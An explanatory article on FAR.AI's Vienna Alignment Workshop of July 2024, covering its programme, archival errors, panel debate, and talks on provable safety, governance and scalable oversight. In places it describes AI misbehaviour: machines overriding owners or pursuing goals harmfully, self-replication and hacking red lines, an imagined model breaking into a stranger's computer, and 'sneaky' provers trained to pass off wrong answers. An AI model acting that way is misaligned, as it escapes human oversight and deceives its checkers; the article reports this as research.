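# The Vienna Alignment Workshop of July 2024 and FAR.AI's published recap

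## The workshop, its organiser and the surviving records

The Vienna Alignment Workshop was a one-day research meeting on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran it in Vienna on Sunday 21 July 2024, as a large machine-learning conference was opening in the same city. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024), the recap FAR.AI published seven weeks later, reports 129 attendees from universities, companies, governments and nonprofits.

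FAR.AI was two years old at the time of the workshop. *What's New at FAR.AI*, a round-up from December 2023, dates its start to July 2022 and describes it as an "AI safety research incubator and accelerator" with twelve full-time staff. It did research, ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety, and organised workshops, mostly for machine-learning researchers, in the hope of drawing more of them into the field. Adam Gleave, a co-founder, headed it then and still does. It has announced more than $30 million in funding, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and has changed how it describes itself. In November 2026 one of its pages was headed *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, and its home page was headed *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit*. The 2023 description probably fits the summer of 2024 better.

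The conference was the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main yearly meetings where researchers in the field present new papers. ICML's home page for the event, *The Forty-First International Conference on Machine Learning* (2024), lists academics, industrial researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs and graduate students among the participants. ICML (2024) reported 9,095 attendees, including those who followed online, and more than 2,600 papers in the main track.

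The most likely reason for the timing is that many machine-learning researchers were already in Vienna for ICML, so a small nonprofit could ask them to stay one more day instead of making a separate trip. FAR.AI had done the same in New Orleans in December 2023, holding a workshop immediately before NeurIPS, another big conference. Its *Events* page also lists a workshop in Seoul on 6 July 2026, the opening day of an ICML that drew 20,456 people in person (ICML, 2026). Organisers outside AI safety also schedule events around conferences. In *Invitation*, Lampert (2024) asked ICML attendees to come to Vienna two days early for a general machine-learning symposium.

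Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic gave the keynote. FAR.AI published the transcript under the wrong heading, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). Leike gave only a "brief teaser" of one project from his time at OpenAI, because a colleague was presenting it at ICML that Tuesday morning and his listeners could hear the full talk there.

The workshop took place on Sunday 21 July, which was the first day of ICML rather than before the conference. ICML's calendar reserved that day for the Expo, the sponsors' part of the conference (ICML, 2024). Tutorials followed on Monday, the main sessions from Tuesday to Thursday, and ICML's own workshops on Friday and Saturday, so researchers who spent Sunday with FAR.AI missed the Expo but none of the papers. One of ICML's own workshops, on Friday 26 July, was also about AI safety, and anyone searching for "the ICML safety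 workshop" of 2024 may well find its page (ICML, 2024). That Friday workshop was a separate event, held in the conference centre, with a call for papers.

### The programme

Following the talks requires some vocabulary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. It depends on people being able to judge the outputs, and they often can't when the work is long or difficult. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone. Leike gives a simple example in his keynote. A reader may struggle to find a bug in a piece of code, but if a second model points to the bug, checking whether it is real should be much easier.

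Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings, whereas ordinary testing examines only its behaviour. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as hacking. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who works on these evaluations, described them in the opening panel, transcribed as *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024). Her examples included persuasion and "cyber offense", and she wanted the results to inform how carefully a developer should deploy a model, or whether to deploy it at all. The programme's headings also include robustness, which is how well a system holds up when somebody is trying to make it fail, and Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that seek quantitative or formal guarantees of a system's safety.

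The programme committee had five members:

- Adam Gleave of FAR.AI
- Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin
- Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind
- Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models
- Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

Three of the five also appeared on stage. Gleave moderated the panel, Trager sat on it and Phuong gave one of the invited talks. Two speakers presented an update from the institute that Rajkumar had helped to found. This is ordinary for a small meeting, but it means the programme reflects some of what this circle thought important in mid-2024 and is not a survey of the field.

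The day had an opening panel, seven invited talks including the keynote, and two sessions of lightning talks, which last a few minutes and cover one project or idea. The table lists the programme, based on the recap and FAR.AI's event page, *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024), with Leike's title corrected.

| Part of the programme | Speakers | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager; Adam Gleave moderating | Current Issues in AI Safety |
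| Guaranteed Safe AI and robustness | Stuart Russell | AI: What If We Succeed? |
| | Nicholas Carlini | Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning |
| Interpretability | Neel Nanda | Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour |
| | David Bau | Resilience and Interpretability |
| Governance and evaluations | Helen Toner | Governance for Advanced General-Purpose AI |
| | Mary Phuong | Dangerous Capability Evals: Basis for Frontier Safety |
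| Keynote | Jan Leike | Supervising AI on Hard Tasks |
| Lightning talks, morning | Aditya Gopalan | Towards Reliable Alignment: Uncertainty-Aware RLHF |
| | Oliver Klingefjord | What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them? |
| | Vincent Conitzer | Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI |
| | Stephen Casper | Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing |
| | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation |
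| Lightning talks, afternoon | Jelena Luketina and Herbie Bradley | Update from the UK AI Safety Institute (a description; neither page has a title) |
| | Ben Bucknall | Open Problems in Technical AI Governance |
| | Zhaowei Zhang | Research Proposal: The Three-Layer Paradigm |
| | Alex Tamkin | Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents |
| | Vikrant Varma | Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery |
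| | Sophie Bridgers | Scalable Oversight: A Rater Assist Approach |

The rows follow the recap, which groups the invited talks by theme rather than by time. Leike seems to have spoken late in the day, since he joked that everyone had already heard "so many versions of scalable oversight". During the panel, Gleave referred to three risks he had described "in an opening talk", which Hadfield repeated back to him as misuse, misalignment and destabilisation. That talk is missing from both pages. Tan says Gleave opened the event with the panel itself, and the event page has no recording of an opening talk.

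Around 250 researchers, by Tan's count, came to an open social after the workshop. That is nearly twice the workshop's attendance, so at least about half of them had not attended the workshop. On Monday nearly 100 people came to an unconference, an informal meeting whose participants propose and run the sessions. It had 18 lightning talks and 5 sessions "on various topics", and it overlapped with ICML's tutorials. Tan names none of Monday's speakers or subjects. This is a pity, because more people gave short talks on Monday than on Sunday, and a programme made by the participants might have been a better sign of what working researchers cared about than one chosen by a committee.

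### Who made the records

FAR.AI made all the main records of the day: the recap, event page, transcripts and video recordings. They are useful for quite different purposes.

The recap, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, is the only surviving record that covers the whole event, and the only source for the social, the unconference and the attendance figure. It gives each invited talk a paragraph and each lightning talk a sentence, in the warm tone that organisers use about their own events (the speakers are "renowned", the discussions "vibrant"). It is good evidence that a talk took place and of its general subject, but weak evidence of how speakers argued or what they conceded, and no evidence of how the audience responded. In October 2026 the live copy still had a block of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text under the title. An earlier copy at another address has the same text without the placeholder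 and with photo captions.

The event page has the committee, a short description and a list of the recorded sessions. It works as an index but has faults.

The transcripts are the best evidence of what people argued, but they are rough. No transcriber is credited, and the mistakes look like those of speech-recognition software, lightly corrected by a person. The misspelled names in the panel transcript are harmless, such as "Kreuger" for David Krueger and "Nick Boston" for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Errors in the keynote transcript could mislead a reader who doesn't know the talk. Leike appears to ask how to elicit a model's "compatibility", but the rest of the talk makes it clear that he meant its capability. Later he appears to propose "temporary evaluations", but he must have said "tamper evaluations", his term for tests that use deliberately planted flaws. The transcripts also lack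 the slides, which matters most when a speaker is explaining a graph.

The videos resolve both problems, and Tan directs readers to FAR.AI's website and YouTube channel for them. Anyone quoting a Vienna speaker on a point that depends on a single word should check the quotation against the video.

### Counts, dates and titles

Some of the numbers in the recap look wrong at first. Tan reports "11 invited speakers", yet only seven people gave invited talks. The figure comes out right if it includes the four panellists. Tan also reports 12 lightning talks and then describes 11. Luketina and Bradley shared one, so 12 people presented, and the likeliest explanation is that somebody counted heads. (A twelfth talk that dropped out of the write-up would fit the figure equally well.)

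The event page has 18 sessions: the panel, the seven invited talks and ten lightning talks. The missing lightning talk is the update from the UK AI Safety Institute, the only talk that the programme describes as coming from a government body. The only record of its content is a single sentence in the recap. Perhaps the government staff preferred not to appear on video, but that is a guess.

FAR.AI's event page correctly dates the workshop to 21 July in its heading, as did an older version of *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, but dates 17 of the 18 sessions below to 20 July. The heading, the recap and Tan's "Monday Unconference" are enough to establish the 21st. Krueger's remarks in the panel are weaker evidence. He twice mentioned a summer school he had been at "yesterday", and *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* advertised one in Prague that ended on 20 July, but the announcement doesn't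 place him there.

Other FAR.AI workshops have the same problem. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* (2024), the page for the next workshop, dates ten sessions to 23 October, although the event took place on 24 and 25 October. *All Recordings*, the index to the whole archive, dates Gleave's opening remarks at the San Diego workshop to 30 November 2025, although that workshop began on 1 December. A website that stores a date as midnight in one time zone and displays it in another would produce this shift, but the cause is conjecture. Adding a day to every date would not correct the archive, because the Bay Area sessions are spread over three dates for a two-day meeting.

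The eighteenth Vienna session is a lightning talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024). The event page and the talk's own page both date it to 25 October 2024, but that can't be right, because Tan had already described the talk on 9 September. The date belongs to the Bay Area workshop, where Casper also spoke, on a different subject, and somebody probably confused the two entries.

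The error most likely to mislead a careful reader is that the archive swaps the titles of Leike's Vienna keynote and his talk at the February 2023 workshop in San Francisco. The Vienna transcript is filed under "Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", but its first sentence introduces a talk on "how to supervise AI on hard tasks", and the web address and the recap both use that title. The San Francisco transcript, Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, begins with "scaling RL from human feedback" as its broad theme, and the list of 2023 recordings in *Alignment Workshop talks* confirms that this was its title.

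Anyone who looks up the keynote by the name in the recap will therefore find a different talk, given in San Francisco seventeen months earlier. The mix-up is easy to miss because in both talks Leike discusses scalable oversight, says that evaluating work is easier than producing it, suggests testing overseers with planted flaws, and ends with the idea of AI systems that do alignment research. The transcripts are the quickest way to tell them apart. The San Francisco one has time stamps and many audience interruptions, while in the Vienna one Leike mentions ICML and refers to OpenAI as a former employer.

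FAR.AI has been slow to correct these errors. An older web address for the San Francisco talk also had the wrong title, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, as early as November 2025. The event page still had the wrong dates and Leike's wrong title in July 2026, two years after the workshop, and the headings of the two transcripts were still swapped that August.

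## The panel and the talks that rested on argument

About half of the longer sessions in Vienna relied on argument rather than new results. Stuart Russell, Helen Toner and the panellists reasoned from economics, analogy and their experience of policy, and David Bau built his talk around a bad night in a hotel. Tan's recap reports their conclusions fairly well but leaves out most of the reasoning and nearly all the disagreement.

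### The panel

Gleave asked the panellists what the core risks are and which areas of research get too little or too much attention. He had suggested three kinds of risk: misuse, where people do harm with AI on purpose; misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend; and destabilisation, which is, in Hadfield's words, "breaking the way the world works". Gleave meant to take questions from the audience, but the four answers used up the time.

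David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, gave the only number, putting the risk of human extinction from AI, or something equally bad, at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". He thought that perfect alignment, which he considers unrealistic, would roughly halve the risk, leaving 35 to 40 per cent even if every system did exactly what its developers wanted. He did not derive the figure, so it is probably best read as a measure of how worried he is.

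Krueger's argument doesn't depend on the number. A company may knowingly release a risky system because otherwise a competitor will win, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. He compared this to greenhouse gases. He disliked the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse, because he thought most of the danger came from people moving fast and not thinking carefully. In another FAR.AI talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he makes the economic argument that safety is expensive, for instance when a human has to stay in the loop, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding extinction, so no single developer has enough reason to pay for it.

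Alex Tamkin of Anthropic took up the gradual version of this worry in his lightning talk. In *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Tamkin (2024) argued that people could lose track of many fast agents working at once, even if each agent were well aligned and easy to understand. He wanted researchers to measure how quickly people's skills decay when they delegate work and how easily they could take back control.

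Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thought the field was "way over focused" on aligning one system at a time. She said economists assume everybody is selfish and, instead of trying to align individuals, ask which institutions, such as property and contract law, would still produce a good result. She wanted AI systems that existing institutions could correct, and asked how a model might "call a lawyer" to find out what the law allows.

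Vincent Conitzer, who works on cooperation between AI systems, gave Hadfield's point a mathematical form. In the game that Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, showed the audience, two agents each have goals almost identical to humanity's, and yet the only equilibrium is terrible for everyone. (An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither agent can improve on alone.)

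The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, works in a similar way. Two agents each pick a whole number from 2 to 100, and people receive the lower number. Each agent values the outcome as people do, except that the agent with the lower number gets a bonus of 2 and the other loses 2. If both pick 100, either can do better by switching to 99, which is worth 101 to it. The other agent then does better with 98, and this continues down to 2. The only equilibrium is for both to pick 2, so people get 2 instead of 100, although neither agent's values differ from people's by more than 2.

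Hadfield has kept working on the institutional side of alignment. In a later talk, *Alignment is social*, she argues that a static document such as a constitution cannot align an AI system, because human norms change and the system has to follow those changes. Her *Talks & Lectures* list includes a March 2026 talk on independent verification organisations at a FAR.AI workshop.

Robert Trager, a political scientist, was interested in when governments act. He thought that if researchers could identify a clear danger threshold, politicians would probably agree not to cross it, and that if systems were safe however people used them, there would be no problem. He expected a situation between these two, in which more performance brings more risk and better safety methods reduce this tradeoff without eliminating it. A developer might then use a safety improvement to build a more powerful system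 at the same level of risk, so Trager thought technical work alone often could not be the full answer.

He therefore wanted technical research that would make governance possible. One example was verification, because countries will not agree to limit an AI race unless each can check that the others are complying. Another was to have companies that rent out computing power act somewhat like banks, which refuse suspicious payments. Researchers would have to find out what these companies can learn about their customers' work from the signals they already receive.

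Victoria Krakovna worried about all three of Gleave's risks, and thought that many machine-learning researchers still dismissed the dangers of agents because they regarded AI as "just a tool". She was somewhat reassured that language models were so far "not that agentic for how capable they are", which suggested slower progress and more time to intervene. She asked mainly for concrete threat models, and for concrete examples of bad behaviour by which a developer would know when to stop.

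Tan writes that the panellists "collectively agreed" that a purely technical focus is insufficient. Nobody asked them whether they agreed with that claim. Hadfield, Krueger and Trager each argued for something close to it, while Krakovna welcomed governance work but focused her answer on technical needs. No one dissented, so Tan's summary is defensible. But the panel included an economist, a political scientist and a computer scientist who has always seen extinction risk as mostly a coordination problem, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the other researchers in the room thought.

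Tan also leaves out the one open disagreement. Krueger had said that AI could amplify existing problems such as inequality. Hadfield replied that safety cannot mean fixing politics and economics and then sticking the result "into the model". Krueger had not proposed that, at least not in the transcript, so Hadfield was answering a stronger claim than his. But they do disagree about how many of the world's problems AI safety should take on.

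### Whose values

Three of the lightning talks were about whose wishes an AI should follow if alignment means doing what people want. Conitzer pointed out that RLHF and similar methods all rely on human judgements at some stage, and that the people making those judgements disagree. He and his co-authors, including Russell, recommend using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In February 2026 he co-organised a workshop on the subject in Paris, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2026 Europe*.

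Oliver Klingefjord objected both to vague words such as "freedom" and to simple averaging. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) presents an alternative that starts with cards describing a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. For example, one person's honesty may involve noticing doubts about their evidence, while another's may involve noticing whether listeners might take the words too strongly. Participants then say which value is wiser in which context. Their answers form a "moral graph", and an algorithm like the one Google used to rank web pages picks out the values that should guide a model in each situation. It is hard to decide who gets to say which values are wiser. The method relies on broad agreement among the participants, so choosing them matters a great deal.

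In *Research Proposal*, Zhaowei Zhang (2024) of Peking University divided the problem into three layers, using the example of Bob, an imagined AI system that helps a chemistry laboratory. Researchers first need to control Bob in real time. They then need to decide whose goals it should serve, since helping one part of the laboratory may slow down the rest. Finally, they need to simulate its effects on society so that regulators can respond. The proposal had no results yet.

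### Russell's case for proof

In *AI*, Stuart Russell (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, began with the premises that AI systems will exceed human abilities and that humans must stay in control of them. He concluded that the only acceptable systems are "provably beneficial" ones, backed by formal mathematical guarantees. The alternative, he said, was to have no computers at all, as in the novel *Dune*. Tan puts the talk under the heading of Guaranteed Safe AI, the subject of a FAR.AI workshop that April, though Russell did not use the phrase.

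He thought the expression "making AI safe" was a trap because it suggests that a finished system arrives, like an alien spaceship, and safety researchers then have to make it safe. He wanted systems that are safe by construction, so that "we don't have to do any testing".

Russell looked for a mathematical problem whose solution people would welcome no matter how well a machine solved it. Giving the machine a fixed objective fails because a machine told to prevent climate change may do so by eliminating the humans who cause it. Training a machine to imitate people also fails, because it may acquire their goals and pursue them for itself. His example was a chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it.

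Russell's own proposal is the assistance game, in which a machine has to act in a person's interests but is explicitly uncertain what those interests are. He said such a machine would defer to people, leave alone the parts of the world it was unsure about, and accept being switched off.

An invented example shows why uncertainty has this effect. Suppose a machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to its owner. Acting immediately has an expected value of 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the owner, who knows the true value and will block a bad plan, it gets +6 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3, so waiting is best. But if the owner makes the wrong call, in either direction, with probability *p*, waiting is worth only 3 − 5*p*. Once *p* exceeds 40 per cent, the machine does better by going ahead without asking. Russell acknowledged this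 kind of difficulty when he said that researchers need to understand how real, imperfectly rational humans play the game.

He acknowledged other gaps. Researchers had a version that could help a player in the video game *Minecraft*, but none ready to replace ChatGPT. They still had to stop machines from satisfying people's preferences by manipulating them. He hoped that many machines playing assistance games would cooperate, but nobody had yet proved it.

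Russell's more modest proposal was to build formal oracles, which only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument and so can only produce true consequences of what people give them. He thought these systems would be fairly easy to prove safe and could still help to design cars and medicines. That seems right for pure mathematics. In medicine, however, an oracle would reason from a model of the human body, and if the model is wrong, a valid deduction from it can still kill a patient.

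### Birds, red lines and the reply

According to Russell, AI companies say they cannot comply with any rule that requires a high-confidence statement about safety. He answered with an invented history of aviation in which the Wright brothers fly their aeroplane in 1903, but investors prefer to breed bigger and bigger birds, which eventually carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in every test they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress to abolish the rules. His point was that if nobody can show a product is safe, the technology its makers chose may be at fault, and the public has no duty to lower its standards for them.

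Since "safe" is too vague to prove, Russell proposed red lines, acts so obviously unacceptable that developers should have to show in advance that their systems will never commit them. His examples included systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers and helping terrorists build biological weapons. Computers would enforce this requirement through proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule. The hardware checks the proof and won't run a program without one. Software might also be designed not to run on hardware that doesn't check proofs, which would push everybody to switch to hardware that does.

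The most serious objection is that such proofs may be unattainable for capable general systems. A proof is easy to check, but somebody first has to write the rule in formal terms and then find the proof. Writing the rule might be possible for copying files, but it is harder for answers about microbiology, because whether an answer helps a terrorist depends on what the words mean and who is asking. Krueger had said on the panel that nobody knew how to establish with high confidence that a system was safe, and Trager worried that the field was putting too much into "first-best solutions" that might not be possible. Russell mentioned the panel at the end of his talk, but only to say that "we should do all of the above".

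Russell's bird story doesn't help him here, because the aeroplane in the story has already flown. In 2024, the only equivalent for general AI was a helper in *Minecraft*. Russell can consistently reply that a system that can't be proved safe shouldn't be deployed, but that means a ban of unknown length, which is much harder to persuade people to accept than a better technology.

His comparisons are also a weak argument for his claim that only mathematical proof is enough, though they are a good one for putting the burden of evidence on developers. Regulators approve medicines on the basis of clinical trials, and aircraft after a great deal of testing. Even the regulator in his story asks only for safety "with very high probability".

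The red line against breaking into other computers would also be awkward to prove. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills on practice machines, and a mistake in the set-up leaves the test connected to the internet. If the model then breaks into a stranger's computer, it has crossed the line while doing the kind of thing the company asked it to do.

In this imagined case, the break-in is unacceptable only because of whose computer it is. A proof about the model alone could not cover a mistake in the surrounding network. Russell's backup, an automatic detector with an off switch, looks more useful here.

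Since Russell's talk, red lines have attracted support well beyond computer science. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for an international agreement on them. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* lists self-replication without human oversight among the dangers. Semafor wrote in *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* that the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to enact them.

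### The association Russell asked for

Russell ended by calling for an international association for AI safety, "which currently we don't have", along with a large research institute and companies that would build provably safe AI. He hoped for news by the end of the year. According to the humanitarian group CDAC Network, now an affiliate of the association, a steering committee chaired by Russell had already been at work since May 2024, two months before Vienna, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) became a nonprofit that November.

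IASEAI held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, with Russell as president and Hadfield on a panel, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI* from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Russell made almost the same argument there as in Vienna, and Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* quotes him as offering a choice between safe and ethical AI and "no AI at all". More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference, in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

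The association now claims over 2,000 members. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna helped to found, published a page about its $1.95 million grant to the association, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The page gives the association's mission as ensuring that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", which is very close to Russell's talk. None of this shows that the Vienna workshop caused these developments, since the committee already existed.

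### What governments were missing

Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, described governments that were nowhere near demanding proofs. In *Governance for Advanced General-Purpose AI*, Toner (2024) found them mostly in "watch and wait" mode eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. They had passed some precautionary rules, usually with the details still to come, but lacked shared concepts, evidence and expert consensus.

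The laws reflected the lack of these concepts. The European Union's AI Act covered "general purpose AI models with systemic risk", which it defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. A White House order covered "dual-use foundation models" and set the threshold at 10²⁶. The European rules would therefore have covered a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the American threshold would have excluded it. China regulated "deep synthesis" and "generative AI" separately, though it defined them in nearly the same way.

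Evidence was limited partly because governments were trying to prevent problems that had not happened yet. Toner suggested that researchers look for early components of those problems, such as deception, in existing models. She also said that thoughtful experts held "wildly different views" about where the field was going, which is difficult for policymakers who want one answer. She asked the audience, most of whom had identified themselves as technical researchers, to seek out people they disagreed with and find out why.

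Tan reports all this but leaves out the politics. Toner also blamed a dysfunctional Congress, a long election season, a shortage of technical staff in government, and what she considered legitimate fears that hasty rules would harm innovation and competition. Better research would help with the last two, but not with the dysfunction in Congress.

Russell holds that if nobody can show a system is safe, its developer should not release it. The governments Toner described responded to the same uncertainty by waiting to act, because nobody could show them exactly what the danger was. Trager had made a similar point on the panel, saying that plenty of people will claim after a disaster that they saw it coming, but a hunch is rarely enough to make a government act beforehand.

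Ben Bucknall of the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed technical work that might help with governance. In his talk, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2024) said that such work can identify where governments need to act, inform their choice between policies, and supply the tools to enforce them. One example was checking that a developer trained a model on the data it claims to have used. The talk previewed a long paper of the same title (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a journal the following year. Tan says Bucknall argued for integrating technical tools with wider frameworks, but he made this point only briefly, as a caution against expecting technology to solve everything, and spent most of his few minutes on the survey.

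Tan says only that the UK AI Safety Institute's update highlighted "global efforts in AI safety". It may have been about the international network of such institutes that political leaders had agreed to form in Seoul two months earlier.

### Bau's night in the hotel

David Bau of Northeastern University had planned to explain what interpretability is for, partly because a speaker had asked whether the field was doing too much of it. He rewrote the talk on the way to Vienna. On Friday 19 July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Bau was stranded in Zurich, in a hotel whose management software had stopped working. The outage also disrupted travel for about a quarter of his audience.

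In *Resilience and Interpretability*, Bau (2024) used the hotel to distinguish reliability, robustness and resilience. A reliable system performs well on average, and a robust one survives the attacks its makers thought of. Resilience means that everything around the system can carry on when something happens that nobody anticipated. By the afternoon, the hotel staff were assigning rooms on paper and letting guests in with a master key. Bau said they could do this because they understood what the software had been doing, had enough control to replace it, and were allowed to use their judgement. They had none of these with the lights and heating, so the front desk could not stop the lights from coming on every hour all night.

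Tan tells the story of the improvising staff but omits the sleepless night, although the argument depends on the contrast between the two. She also leaves out most of what Bau said about power. He blamed the closed structure of the AI industry for making people feel that they have to accept whatever a model does. He estimated that training a large model costs about $100 million in electricity and adjusting one about $1,000, but the same companies keep both to themselves. Even a model that anyone may download can be too expensive to run. Meta was about to release one with 405 billion parameters, and Bau estimated that the hardware to run it would cost about $2 million. He was recruiting early users for his own remedy, a publicly funded service that lets scientists inspect and change large models on shared machines.

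He had results on control. His group can find where a model stores a fact, such as which instrument Miles Davis played, and edit it directly. They used the same method on an image generator that drew only male doctors, and within minutes it was drawing a more varied group.

The hotel story supports only part of this argument. The staff knew what the software was for, but not necessarily how it worked inside, and they got guests into their rooms with a metal key and a sheet of paper. The story strongly supports keeping manual fallbacks and giving people authority to use them. Interpretability would matter more in the case of the lights, where there was no fallback and someone had to make the system itself work properly. Bau's group has kept the framework since, and Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* presents understanding, control and power as the goals of interpretability research.

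## The talks that reported experiments and tests

The other four invited speakers, Jan Leike, Nicholas Carlini, Neel Nanda and Mary Phuong, mostly described experiments that they or other researchers had run. Readers can compare much of what they said with published papers. This is worth doing for Leike's keynote, because each of his three experiments had partly disappointing results.

### Judging work without an answer key

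Leike was interested in yes-or-no judgements for which nobody has the right answer. His examples included whether a statement is true, which of two replies is less offensive, and whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long task. In 2024 companies could still pay people to make most of these judgements. Leike expected the tasks to become too hard for those people, and asked how developers could then get a model to use all its ability on a task, which is called full elicitation.

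In his view, developers can either use scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people to judge, or train a model on tasks that people judge well and rely on it to generalise to the rest. At the extreme, a developer would collect ordinary human feedback "and then hope for the best". Leike had been sceptical of that but thought somebody should test it.

It is also hard to tell whether either approach is working without right answers. Researchers can test a program by running it, or pay experts for better answers than ordinary raters give. But no one wants to let an agent act just to find out whether it hurts people, and at some point there are no better experts to hire.

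Leike proposed planting flaws instead. Someone deliberately damages a model's answer, so the new version is almost certainly worse than the original, however good or bad the original was. For example, if a judge picks the original in 80 of 100 such pairs when working alone and in 95 with AI help, the help is working, at least for that kind of flaw. However, planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes models really make. Leike's other measure, the adversarial evaluation, uses a model trained to insert flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible.

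### Three experiments at OpenAI

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and that ceiling the large model recovered. If the small model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90, and the large model reaches 75, it has recovered half the gap.

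On 22 standard language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling, predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, models usually recovered about a tenth of it and almost never more than a fifth. RLHF depends on reward modelling, so this was the result Leike cared about, and he took it as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. He cautioned that this was reasoning by analogy, since humans differ from small models.

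The analogy may understate the difficulty of supervising superhuman models. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's models imitate a small model's mistakes. Their large models' pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work, whereas a superhuman model's will include few superhuman examples.

Leike did not mention the paper's most encouraging result. When the researchers also rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, the share recovered on language tasks rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. This result came from pairing the smallest supervisor with the largest student, and no method they tried worked in every setting.

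Aditya Gopalan's lightning talk raised a different problem with reward models. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) described training ten of them independently on the same data and finding that they often scored the same answer quite differently. He proposed limiting a language model's training wherever the reward scores are uncertain.

OpenAI tested one of the simplest forms of scalable oversight, a model that points out bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and rank critiques of the altered code. They then trained a critic on those rankings with RLHF.

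The critic caught more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. Without the special training, a model would need roughly 30 times as much pretraining compute to match the critic. Leike noted that the test bugs came from the same source as the training bugs, so "of course, they're gonna do well". On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63 per cent of the time. However, the critic reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did.

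Leike considered the real test to be whether people judge better with a critic's help. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Those who also saw critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike's conclusion was "maybe". McAleese and colleagues are harsher in their appendix, calling the results "broadly negative". They suspect the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would stump people but gave the critic only one attempt at each. Leike hoped that a stronger model would produce a clearer effect.

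Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, described one way AI assistance can mislead human raters. Her team at Google DeepMind gave raters an AI fact-checker. Raters may do better on average with the assistant but worse than they would alone when it is wrong, because they trust it too much. She had no concrete results to share in Vienna, but Bridgers, Jain and colleagues have since written up the work.

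Leike's team designed the last experiment to make a model's answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve grade-school maths problems in two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier, typically a model with about a thousandth of the large one's pretraining compute, learned to tell right from wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. (Leike spoke of the two provers as separate models, but in the paper they are one model with different prompts.)

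People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful ones, which surprised Leike because the model had only learned to convince another model. By the end, the model was better at maths than the one the researchers had started with, but its solutions were only as easy to check.

A model trained only to get the right answer did even better at maths, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in ability a "legibility tax". Leike thought a model might avoid much of this tax by working out the answer first and then writing a clear solution, but his team had not tried this. The training method also needs known answers, so it does not yet solve the problem he began with.

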